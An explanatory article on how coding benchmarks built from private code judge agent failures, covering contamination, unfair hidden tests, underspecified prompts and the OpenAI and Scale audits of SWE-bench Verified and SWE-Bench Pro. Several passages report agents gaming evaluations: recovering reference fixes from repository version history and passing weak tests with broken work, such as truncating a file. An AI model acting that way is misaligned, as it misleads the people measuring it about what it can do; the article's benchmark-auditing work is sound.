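# Coding benchmarks built from private code: human baselines, poorly specified tasks and what a failure rate means

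## How does a benchmark built from private code decide that an agent failed?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code, step by step, until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Its harness is the software that gives the model its tools and context and runs it in a loop. Researchers measure coding agents with benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with a grader, usually a batch of automated tests, that marks each attempt as passed or failed. In a private-codebase benchmark, the tasks come from code that isn't public, such as a company's product or an AI laboratory's internal tools. The failure rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as failed, whatever the cause.

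Getting a score from a public benchmark takes much less work, but public code ends up in training data, answers included, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in several leading models, using a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Every model could reproduce the original fix, or word-for-word details of the problem statement, for at least some of the tasks. A model is much less likely to have seen a company's unpublished code.

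Companies also want to know how an agent does on their own work, which may be very different from fixing Python bugs. For *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark at Meta from requests that developers had typed to an in-house assistant. Most of its tasks are in Hack, Meta's own programming language. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had already questioned whether results on a dozen famous repositories would carry over to closed-source code.

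### From a merged change to a task

Most coding benchmarks, including those built from private code, follow some version of a method that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced using public code. They build tasks from pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, with a description and tests, that a developer submits for review before anyone merges it into the main code. Once merged, it already contains most of what a benchmark task needs: a change somebody wanted, a solution somebody else approved, and tests.

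Suppose a company sells invoicing software and has a ticket that reads "add CSV export to the invoices page". CSV is a plain-text format for tables that puts each row on its own line and separates the values with a comma or another character. A developer writes a function called `export_invoices_csv` and connects it to a new button. She separates the values with semicolons because many customers' spreadsheets use the comma as the decimal sign. She adds a test, a colleague approves the pull request, and the change is merged. Some months later, the company decides to build a benchmark.

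The first step is to choose code changes. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed test files. After further filtering, 2,294 remained. Companies add their own filters. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues at the data company Databricks wanted recent changes that were written by people, confined to a few modules and accompanied by good tests. The CSV change meets all of these criteria.

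Next the builders restore the base commit, the state of the code just before the original human change. The agent will start from there, in a copy of the repository that has no export button. (Meta's shared repository depends too heavily on live services for this, so Jha and colleagues take today's code and reverse the one change.)

The next step is to write the prompt, and benchmarks do this in very different ways. Jimenez and colleagues combined the issue's title, its body and any comments posted before the first commit. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), another Meta project, gives the agent the title and summary of the merged change, while Jha and colleagues keep the developer's request verbatim. Gaba and colleagues usually rewrote the pull request's description as a goal with constraints. They removed any account of the solution, because explaining why a fix is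 right makes the task too easy.

That deletion is easy to get wrong. In the invented case, the developer's description mentioned semicolons as a detail of how her export works. The deletion removed that detail along with the rest of the solution, leaving only the ticket's one line as the prompt.

Builders have to hide the tests from the agent too. They split the original change by file into the tests and the reference fix, which many papers call the gold patch, and give the agent neither part. Gaba and colleagues saw a few scores that looked too good, read the records of those runs, and found that the merged solution could still be recovered from the repository's version history. They now disconnect the working copy from the repository during each run.

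The agent then works with the tools the harness provides until it declares the task finished or hits a limit. The grader adds the hidden tests to the agent's version of the code, runs them and records the result.

### What counts as a pass

The hidden tests come in two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the base commit and pass once the reference fix is applied, so they check for the change the ticket requested. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and are meant to catch an agent that breaks something else. An attempt passes only if every hidden test passes.

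The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and only one fail-to-pass test. Most tasks in the benchmark of Jha and colleagues have one or two fail-to-pass tests. So on a typical task, whether the agent is judged to have done what the ticket asked depends on one short piece of code that one developer wrote for her own purposes.

An agent can fail for reasons unrelated to what the tests check. Jimenez and colleagues give a change a score of zero if the grader cannot apply it to the code after one attempt at automatic repair, and they count a test missing from the output as failed. Shahidi and colleagues count a run that produced no output as a failure. In their comparison of two OpenAI models, such runs made up 10% of all attempts by GPT-5.4, which had a failure rate of 39.5%, so about a quarter of its recorded failures had no output to grade.

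A benchmark also needs a rule for runs that reach the time limit. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran agents on a suite that included 179 tasks from four private production codebases, with a 20-minute limit on each run. When a run was cut off, the grader tested whatever change was present. Of 81 such runs, 22 passed. Under the rule in the study's planning documents, which treated a timeout as a failure, those 22 would have counted as failures.

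The five private benchmarks that Shahidi and colleagues studied had no fail-to-pass tests on record, so an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's work) compared the agent's change with the reference fix and scored it out of 100. The pass mark was between 60 and 80.

### The before-and-after check

Before adding a task to a benchmark, careful builders check that it passes the reference fix and fails an empty change, which leaves the code at the base commit. Fullscript, a company that built 36 tasks from the repository of its service for interpreting clinical lab results, calls this check a red-to-green gate, and Arjmandi calls it polarity.

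The check takes little work and finds real faults. Arjmandi's version caught a defective reference fix before any scored run. In SWE-bench, trying to install the code and run the tests before and after the fix generally eliminated half of the candidate tasks.

Running a test once on the old code and once on the new code is not quite enough. Jha and colleagues point out that an infrastructure fault can make an unrelated test fail on the old code. If the test then passes on the new code, it looks like a fail-to-pass test, and the agent would have to pass a test unrelated to its task. The researchers therefore run every candidate test three times on the old code, treat the first two runs as a warm-up and accept the test only if it fails on the third. They also discard failures whose logs match known infrastructure errors.

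Now take the invoice task through the check. Its hidden test might look like this:

```python
from invoices.models import Invoice
from invoices.export import export_invoices_csv

def test_export():
    text = export_invoices_csv([Invoice("A-17", "Meyer", 120)])
    assert text.splitlines()[1] == "A-17;Meyer;120"
```

The test fails on the base commit because the function it imports doesn't exist there. It passes with the developer's fix, so the task is included in the benchmark.

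An agent gets the prompt "add CSV export to the invoices page". It adds a button labelled "Export CSV" and writes a function called `invoices_to_csv` that separates the values with commas. Every older test still passes, and a user who clicks the button gets a file with the right invoices in it. But the hidden test imports a function with a different name, which the prompt doesn't mention. The test stops at its second line with an import error, and the grader records a failure. Even if the agent had guessed the name, the test would have failed at its last line, which checks for semicolons between the values.

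The before-and-after check could not have caught this. It runs the hidden tests on only two of the many possible versions of the code, and shows that the reference fix, which the tests were written around, passes and that the unchanged code fails. A failure can be blamed on the agent only if every correct change would pass, including those nobody at the company thought of, and if the prompt and the code together are enough for a competent programmer to arrive at a correct change.

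(There is a gap on the other side as well. Nothing in the check rules out a half-finished x that passes.)

### Real tasks with the same fault

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude tasks whose tests call functions or classes that first appear in the reference fix. They reasoned that such names are typically arbitrary and that the task may be impossible even for human developers. They dropped any task whose test logs from the unfixed code contained an import or attribute error.

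OpenAI describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, and many valid solutions fail on the import.

A filter that strict also tends to exclude feature requests, since new features often need new functions, and it would exclude the invoice task. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which includes 276 tasks from startups' private code, keeps feature requests. Its prompts give the class and function names that the tests call, where relevant, and a list of requirements written by people who could see the tests. Done well, this would have given the agent both the name and the semicolons. Gaba and colleagues sometimes changed the tests by hand, for instance where a test required an exact string but different wording would have worked just as well.

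The fault seems common enough in private code to matter. Roughly 30 of Arjmandi's 179 repository tasks import internal names exactly as the original developer wrote them, and all of them had passed the before-and-after check. Arjmandi accepts that this lowers the solve rate regardless of how hard the tasks are, but kept no record of which tasks they were, so nobody can now work out by how much.

An LLM judge has the same problem. On 142 tasks, the judge that Shahidi and colleagues used passed the reference fix every time and never passed an empty change. But when engineers reviewed 58 of its verdicts from a separate sample, they rated five as plainly wrong. In all five, the judge had failed a solution to a task whose description left out details of the reference fix.

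The most likely explanation, given in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is that developers write tests to validate one specific change and have no reason to set a standard that any correct solution could meet. The invoice developer only wanted to know whether her own function worked.

Contamination can hide this kind of fault on public code. One task from the web framework Django has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from Django's published release notes. The invoice task has no such notes for a model to memorize. Moving to private code therefore removes a source of undeserved passes, but it leaves the existing undeserved failures in place and adds some on tasks that models would otherwise have passed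 from memory.

A recorded failure is therefore evidence about the agent, the prompt, the tests and the code together, and the central question about any failure rate on private code is how much of it is due to the agent. Even a single failure may be only partly the agent's fault. Suppose that every other export in the invoicing software already uses semicolons. An attentive programmer would have checked and done the same, so the commas are at least partly the agent's mistake. But even an attentive programmer could not have discovered the name `export_invoices_csv`, so the agent is not at fault for missing it.

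## Why is a score on private code hard to check?

To find out what caused a failure, someone has to examine the task. When the code is private, only its owner and people the owner gives access to can do that. Publishing the tasks would let anyone check them, but models could then learn the answers, which is the contamination that keeping the code private is meant to reduce.

### What secrecy protects against

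In February 2026, OpenAI tested models for contamination from SWE-bench Verified. For each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 then spent 15 turns trying different prompts on another model to find out what it had memorized. A judge model rated the answers, and where the signs of memorization were strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, produced the corrected validation pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment from a fix to the astronomy library Astropy.

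That shows what models can recall under persistent questioning, but there is less evidence of how often memory helps in an ordinary run. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible, including the `edit_only` task. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 were solved from memory. But 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

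Bad tasks can also go unnoticed when a model remembers the answers, because reviewers tend to start with the tasks that models fail. OpenAI chose 138 tasks for review because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. A task with an unfair test that o3 could pass every time from memory would not have been among them.

The problem has since appeared in newer benchmarks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 had a footnote about evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 include a similar footnote.

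### What outsiders can do with public tasks

Anyone can open SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and check them for errors. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 of these tasks. One came from the open-source project flipt, whose developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the older tests, so an agent that gets the operator right fails the task.

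Other people found faults by running the benchmark themselves. Morph (2026), a company that sells models and search tools for coding agents, lists several reports that users filed with the benchmark's makers. According to one, the grader marked slow test suites as failures, with no visible error, because one way of running it had a 60-second timeout. According to another, a task's written requirement is to return an empty value, but the agent must return a "1" to pass the hidden test.

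Reruns are useful even when nobody finds a bug. In the makers' early results, GPT-5 scored 36.3% on the public tasks with no cost limit and up to 250 turns per task. On their later leaderboard, the same model scored 41.8% under the same limits. Anyone can rerun the public tasks to investigate the 5.5-point difference. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes separate runs by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which uses the same setup for every model.

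Outsiders can do none of this when the tasks are private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from production code that the company licensed from businesses. The company tested eight combinations of model and harness in 640 runs, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 38.8%. If one of the ten tasks had an impossible test, no agent could score above 90%, and a reader of the results couldn't tell. AI laboratories' internal benchmarks can be even more opaque. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on one called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but, as Ganhotra notes, disclosed nothing about its contents or vetting.

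### One benchmark with public and private code

SWE-Bench Pro is the best available case for studying the trade, because its makers used both kinds of code. Deng and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. They divided 1,865 tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, and anyone can download it.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale keeps it back so that it can later check whether models have become too closely fitted to the public tasks.
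- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 repositories that belonged to startups. Scale approached the companies and bought the code. It publishes scores on this set but says it cannot release the tasks for legal reasons.

The open-source repositories all have copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this legal requirement to deter AI companies from training on the code. The code is still on the internet, though, and only the commercial set uses code that isn't public.

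The table gives scores from the benchmark's release in September 2025 and from Morph's copy of Scale's leaderboards, made a year later. None of the strongest current models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, had a score on either leaderboard.

| Model | Year | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
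| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Every model does worse on the commercial code. Scale's research team called this a critical finding when it announced the benchmark, and took it to mean that models are less capable of solving new problems in commercial codebases. The team described the commercial leaderboard as a measure of "true generalization".

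Comparing runs with different limits can make the drop in scores look much larger than it is. Scale originally limited each agent to 50 turns and $2 per task. It later ran the public tasks again with 250 turns and no cost limit, and Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. Morph's table lists that 42.7% next to the 9.1% from the commercial set, which makes the drop look like 34 points, but about 25 of those points come from the looser limits.

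Some of the drops are also small enough to be noise. Claude Opus 4.6's score drops by 4.8 points, give or take about seven based on the published error margins. GPT-5.4's drop of 15.7 points is well outside that range. So there is probably a real drop to explain, but it may be much smaller for some models than for others.

### Why might scores be lower on the commercial code?

Scale attributes the drop to agents being worse at working in unfamiliar code. That's plausible, because a model trained on a popular project's code, documentation and years of discussion can work in that project more easily, even if the particular fix wasn't in its training data. It doesn't have that advantage in a startup's repository. But at least four other things could cause the same drop.

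**The commercial tasks may simply be harder.** Deng and colleagues describe the reference fixes as averaging 107 lines across four files, but they did all their detailed analysis on the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial code. They also write that each repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks, which can't be true of the commercial set, where 276 tasks come from 18 repositories, or about 15 each. Scores also vary widely between repositories. In some of the public ones no model solved even 10% of the tasks, while in others certain models solved more than half. A drop of five or ten points could therefore result from which startups were willing to sell their code.

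**The public scores may be too high.** If models remember some public answers, they score lower on private code even though they are just as good at programming. OpenAI found contamination when it ran its test on SWE-Bench Pro, but much less of it, and no model could recite a complete fix.

Agents can also find answers without remembering them. In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had dug the fix out of the repository's version history in 21% of 100 tasks. The user was running mini-swe-agent, the harness behind all four of the 2026 results in the table, and Morph notes that Scale hasn't said whether it used a version with the hole closed. This doesn't fit the pattern of drops very well, however. If looking up answers had inflated only the public scores, Opus 4.6 should have one of the larger drops, and it has the smallest of the four. (Unless the commercial tasks had the same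 hole, which nobody outside Scale can check.)

**The commercial prompts may leave out more.** Scale's writers added requirements to the prompts, and without them GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. That 17.5-point loss is larger than the 10.2-point drop between the public and commercial sets. If the writers were noticeably less thorough on the commercial tasks, that alone could account for much of the drop. They may well have had less to work from, since open-source projects usually discuss changes in public, while a startup may settle them in a meeting.

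**Some requirements may exist only in employees' heads.** If the invoice task was the company's first export, nothing in the code would call for semicolons, and only the people who answer customers' emails might know the reason for them. A prompt writer hired by Scale wouldn't know it, and would have to notice the semicolon in the test and state it as a requirement.

Whichever explanation is right, a company can treat the commercial score as a rough warning about how an agent will do on its own code, provided its tasks resemble Scale's. But somebody who uses the score to judge the model's ability needs to know whether the agent was worse at the work or lacked information that no newcomer could have had.

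### What a human score on both sets would separate

Deng and colleagues don't report a human score for either set. Scale could measure one by hiring engineers who had never seen any of the repositories, giving them the same prompts as the agents and grading them with the same hidden tests.

The engineers might solve 80% of the public tasks and 65% of the commercial ones. Since they had memorized neither set, the commercial tasks would have to be harder, have worse prompts or tests, or lack necessary knowledge. If the engineers solved 80% of both, those explanations would be much weaker, and the agents' drop would more likely come from memory of the public code or from weakness on unfamiliar code.

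Scale could narrow down the cause further by giving the commercial tasks to the startups' own engineers, leaving out anyone who remembered the original change. If they passed tasks that the hired engineers failed, the hired engineers probably lacked something insiders know. If the insiders also failed, someone would need to read the tests.

Human scores can't show whether models do worse on private code because they memorized public code or because they are weak on unfamiliar code. In either case, people would do equally well on both. A better test would compare each model's results on public tasks from the same repositories, before and after its training data ends. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the later tasks, even though it was trained on the project's earlier code. The held-out set can reveal whether developers have tuned their models to the 731 published tasks, but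 its code is also public, so models may have trained on it.

### An audit that stopped at the public set

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It had audited only the 731 public tasks. The audit required the prompts, the hidden tests, records of models' attempts and working copies of the repositories. AI agents used these copies to run the tests and look for conventions in nearby code. Five engineers also reviewed each suspect task.

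Nobody has published a comparable audit of the commercial set, so its flaw rate is unknown. The same company made both sets by much the same method, which is a reason to expect some broken tasks. But the two sets' code, original tests and written records came from different places, so the commercial set's rate could be higher or lower than 30%.

Scale doesn't seem to have answered the audit directly. Its closest thing to a reply is a new version of the public set, released on 22 September 2026, with 642 tasks instead of 731. According to Morph, Scale reports that the reference fix passes on all 642. That doesn't show the tests are fair, because the reference fix for the invoice task also passes that task's unfair test. The new version doesn't include the commercial tasks.

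Scale also has a financial tie to a company whose model it scores. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads the commercial leaderboard. There is no sign that Scale favoured it, and the same model leads on the public set, where other people can run the tasks. For the commercial set, they have to rely on the scores Scale reports.

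### Publishing part of a benchmark

Some newer benchmarks release part of their task set and keep the rest secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) consists of 100 new tasks that engineers wrote for open-source projects, and it released 24 of them with their graders and results. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), from the coding platform Replit, tests whether agents can build whole web products. It released eight of its 17 products and held out the other nine.

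Checking published tasks works only if they resemble the hidden ones. SWE-Bench Pro falls short here because its public and commercial tasks come from different kinds of code. A random sample would be much better, but even if readers checked 24 randomly chosen tasks and found nothing wrong, the true share of bad tasks could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level.

A company that can't release any code could still publish more than a score. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail: what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests depend on, what the makers did about leaks, and a separate score on the cleaner tasks. He would apply this to internal benchmarks too. Outsiders would still have to trust the owner, but they would have specific claims to question. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro doesn't meet this standard, even though the tasks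 are public. It published the share of broken tasks but not a label for each task, so outsiders can't check whether Scale's new version leaves out the tasks OpenAI's reviewers rejected.

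## In what ways can the task be at fault instead of the agent?

Nearly everything known about faulty coding tasks comes from public benchmarks. Companies build tasks from private code in much the same way, so they can expect the same kinds of fault, though perhaps not in the same proportions.

A faulty task can cause a false rejection, where the grader fails a correct change, or a false acceptance, where it passes a wrong or incomplete one. The table lists five flaws that cause these errors. The first four are the categories OpenAI used when it audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the fifth.

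| Flaw | What is wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test requires a detail of the reference fix that the task never asked for | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits something the tests require, and the code gives no reasonable way to infer it | False rejection |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to behaviour that the tests reject | False rejection |
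| Low-coverage test | The test checks too little of the requested change | False acceptance |
| Broken environment | The grading setup decides the result, whatever the agent wrote | Mostly false rejection |

### A correct diagram and an import error

The pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation` began with a user's complaint that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, ignored type hints. Programmers can add these hints to Python code to note what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gave a small class as an example and wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

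The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function, named it `get_annotation`, and had the test file import it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent could put the same logic in a function with another name, or in an existing function, and pyreverse would still draw the right diagram. But Python stops at this line, before running any of the tests in the file. An agent that changed nothing would get the same import error, so the test log doesn't distinguish a good solution from an empty one.

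Strict tests can also require a message to have specific wording. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, describe a task from Astropy whose issue asks for an error that tells users which required columns are missing, but the hidden test accepts only the developer's exact sentence.

### Three bugs fixed, one described

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

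x^n ≡ a (mod p),

which means that x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the prompt for sympy-18199, the function misses a root when a is a multiple of p. In `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, for example, 17 × 17 leaves no remainder when divided by 17, and neither does 0 to the fifth power, so 0 is a root. The function didn't return it. An agent can repair this by checking whether p divides a and, if so, including 0 in the answer.

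The original pull request closed three separate issues, and according to its description, the function now supports composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime). The benchmark's prompt includes the text of only one issue, but the hidden tests cover all three. When OpenAI ran this task, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

An agent that fails the pylint task this way has done all the work requested, while one that fails the SymPy task has left out real work that nobody told it to do. OpenAI first called these faults "narrow" and "wide" tests, and later renamed them overly strict tests and underspecified prompts. The new names suggest different repairs. The pylint test could be loosened so that it checks the diagram, and the two missing issues could be added to the SymPy prompt. The boundary isn't sharp, since putting the name `get_annotation`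 in the pylint prompt would work too. The invoice task has both faults, because its five-line test checks for a function name that one developer chose arbitrarily and for semicolons that customers need.

Omitted requirements also turn up in benchmarks that people write from scratch. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. In the `query-optimize` task, the grader checked that the agent had left a database file unchanged, byte for byte. The original instructions left out this requirement, which the repaired version mentions.

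### One space or two

Scale added requirements and function names to SWE-Bench Pro's prompts, which should prevent both faults, but whoever writes this text can make mistakes.

One task concerns Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. (OpenAI doesn't name the project, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* does.) The agent has to turn entries in a book's table of contents into lines of text, and the prompt specifies the format down to individual spaces. Here is the prompt's example, followed by the line that the hidden test requires:

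```text
" | Chapter 1 | 1"
"  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

The prompt has one space before the first bar and the test has two, so an agent would fail by following the instructions exactly and pass by carelessly adding a space. Reading the surrounding code more closely wouldn't obviously help, because a programmer who found two spaces there would still have an explicit instruction to use one.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale's account of how it rebuilt the public set, gives another example. In a task from the security scanner vuls, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac, including one whose name the scanner can't read. The prompt said to preserve names exactly, apart from trimming whitespace, so agents used the name of the application's folder, `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the reference fix removes the ending. None of Scale's earlier test configurations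 had solved the task. After Scale added a sentence to the prompt saying that the ending should be removed, all five systems it tested solved it.

Dan and colleagues correctly class this as an unstated requirement, but the instruction to preserve names also pushed agents towards the wrong answer. Many faulty tasks fit more than one category, so the count in each category depends partly on which fault a reviewer considers the main one.

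### Passing with a cache that stores nothing

Low-coverage tests are harder to notice, because people rarely investigate a pass. Dan and colleagues found a flipt task in which the agent has to add a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the program from fetching them again. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so an agent could pass with a `setJSON` function that saves nothing and a `getJSON` function that never finds anything.

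Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, searched for such passes systematically. For each passing attempt, an AI agent lists the prompt's requirements, looks for any that the attempt may have missed, and writes a test for each of those. It keeps a test only if the reference fix passes and the attempt fails. Another agent then checks that the prompt requires the tested behaviour, since otherwise the test might fail the attempt only for differing from the reference fix.

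Across five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts broke a requirement. In one of their examples, a compressed file had to be smaller than another, and the official test compared only the lengths. The agent shortened the file by cutting off its end, so it no longer decompresses. The 34.4% is a share of attempts, not the share of tasks with weak tests, and it relies on a model's reading of each prompt. But every verdict comes with a test that other people can run.

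### When the grading setup fails

Some tasks have a fair prompt and fair tests but can't be graded properly on the machine that runs them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the research group leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Typically, the tests need internet access or the supporting software doesn't match the version of the code. Agents had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run elsewhere, so most of these tasks can be solved on a working setup.

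Dan and colleagues describe a subtler case, again in flipt. Every correct solution has to edit a configuration file that the hidden tests also edit. The old grader tried to apply the tests' edit on top of the agent's version, couldn't, and recorded a failure. Conflicts of this kind spoiled 44 runs. A task from another project, teleport, needed a piece of security software that was missing from the test machine, so the test skipped itself and the grader counted that as a failure.

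Scale repaired or removed 480 public tasks, and it attributes the problems in 247 of them to the grader or the environment. Some of those 247 may still have been solvable before the changes, because many of the repairs only narrowed the set of tests that the grader runs, which prevents crashes and timeouts that might have affected only some attempts.

The before-and-after check should catch a setup that fails every time, because the reference fix would fail too. It can miss a setup that fails only occasionally, or only when an agent's change differs harmlessly from the reference fix. It can also miss a setup that breaks later. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks they repaired had stopped working properly because outside software or websites had changed.

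### Written for colleagues

Most of these faults don't come from bad work by the original developers. A ticket only has to tell a colleague what to do, and she can ask questions if she wasn't in the meeting where the team discussed it. The tests only have to check the change she eventually makes.

A hidden test can depend on decisions made after the user's report was written, as in a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing anything. He didn't say what should change. In the pull request, the developers decided to keep the setting for the time being but warn people that it would disappear, and they agreed on the wording of the warning. The hidden test requires that exact wording, but the agent sees only the user's report. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

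Wang and colleagues looked for mismatches of this sort in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by comparing each issue with its pull request and the discussions around both. They found them in 68 tasks, some of which had more than one problem. In 22, the pull request did more than the issue described, as with SymPy. In 18, people had added to the issue or changed it in later discussion. In 30, the reference fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, and needed a later repair. In those 30 tasks, the tests may favor solutions that repeat the original developer's mistake.

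### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that o3 failed

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its prompt was and how unfair its tests were, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. On that basis, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified prompts and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. It accepted that this would remove some good tasks, since one reviewer's objection was enough to discard a task.

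By early 2026, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it went back to the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5% had overly strict tests.
- 18.8% had tests for functionality that the prompt didn't describe.
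- 5.1% had other problems.

That comes to 82 tasks, all of which had passed the screening in 2024.

The 59.4% is the share of bad tasks in a sample that OpenAI selected because a strong model had trouble with them, so it doesn't estimate the share in the whole benchmark. Unfair tests can cause that trouble, so the sample is likely to contain a higher share of bad tasks. Wang and colleagues found mismatches in 13.6% of all 500 tasks. The share was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, and 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

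The audit gives a minimum for the whole set. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would still make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be much higher, because an agent can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choice as the original developer. The audit is also likely to miss low-coverage tests. These make a task easier to pass, so o3 would tend to solve such tasks and OpenAI's engineers would not review them.

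*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the prompt and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as unfair only if both models answered no. On tasks where earlier evidence suggested the right answer, this method flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The newer figure seems more believable, because OpenAI's engineers found 82 bad tasks while looking at barely a quarter of the benchmark.

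### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit started with all 731 public tasks instead of a selection of failures. An automated filter checked each task's prompt, tests and records of models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. A researcher then read their summaries and decided that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, were broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, forming their own opinions from the prompt, the tests and the reference fix before they could use the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI based its estimate of about 30% on these two counts.

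The engineers and the agents agreed more about whether tasks were broken than about why. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. The two groups differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

These figures describe the whole public set, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any fault the filter missed. Scale's later work suggests that the filter could have missed some. Dan and colleagues added previously unstated requirements to the prompts of 119 tasks, and 94 of those additions came from a final read-through of the whole set, after two targeted audits.

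Scale repaired or removed 480 tasks, far more than OpenAI's estimate would suggest, but more than half of them had grader or environment faults, which weren't among OpenAI's categories. Scale's total for unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests is 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to what OpenAI's agents found. The two lists may not contain the same tasks, though, and Scale may have clarified some prompts that most agents could already follow.

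### Where fair ambiguity ends

Every prompt leaves out some details, and part of a programmer's job is to work them out. Reviewers therefore have to distinguish fair ambiguity, which a competent programmer could resolve by reading the code, from underspecification, which can't be resolved that way.

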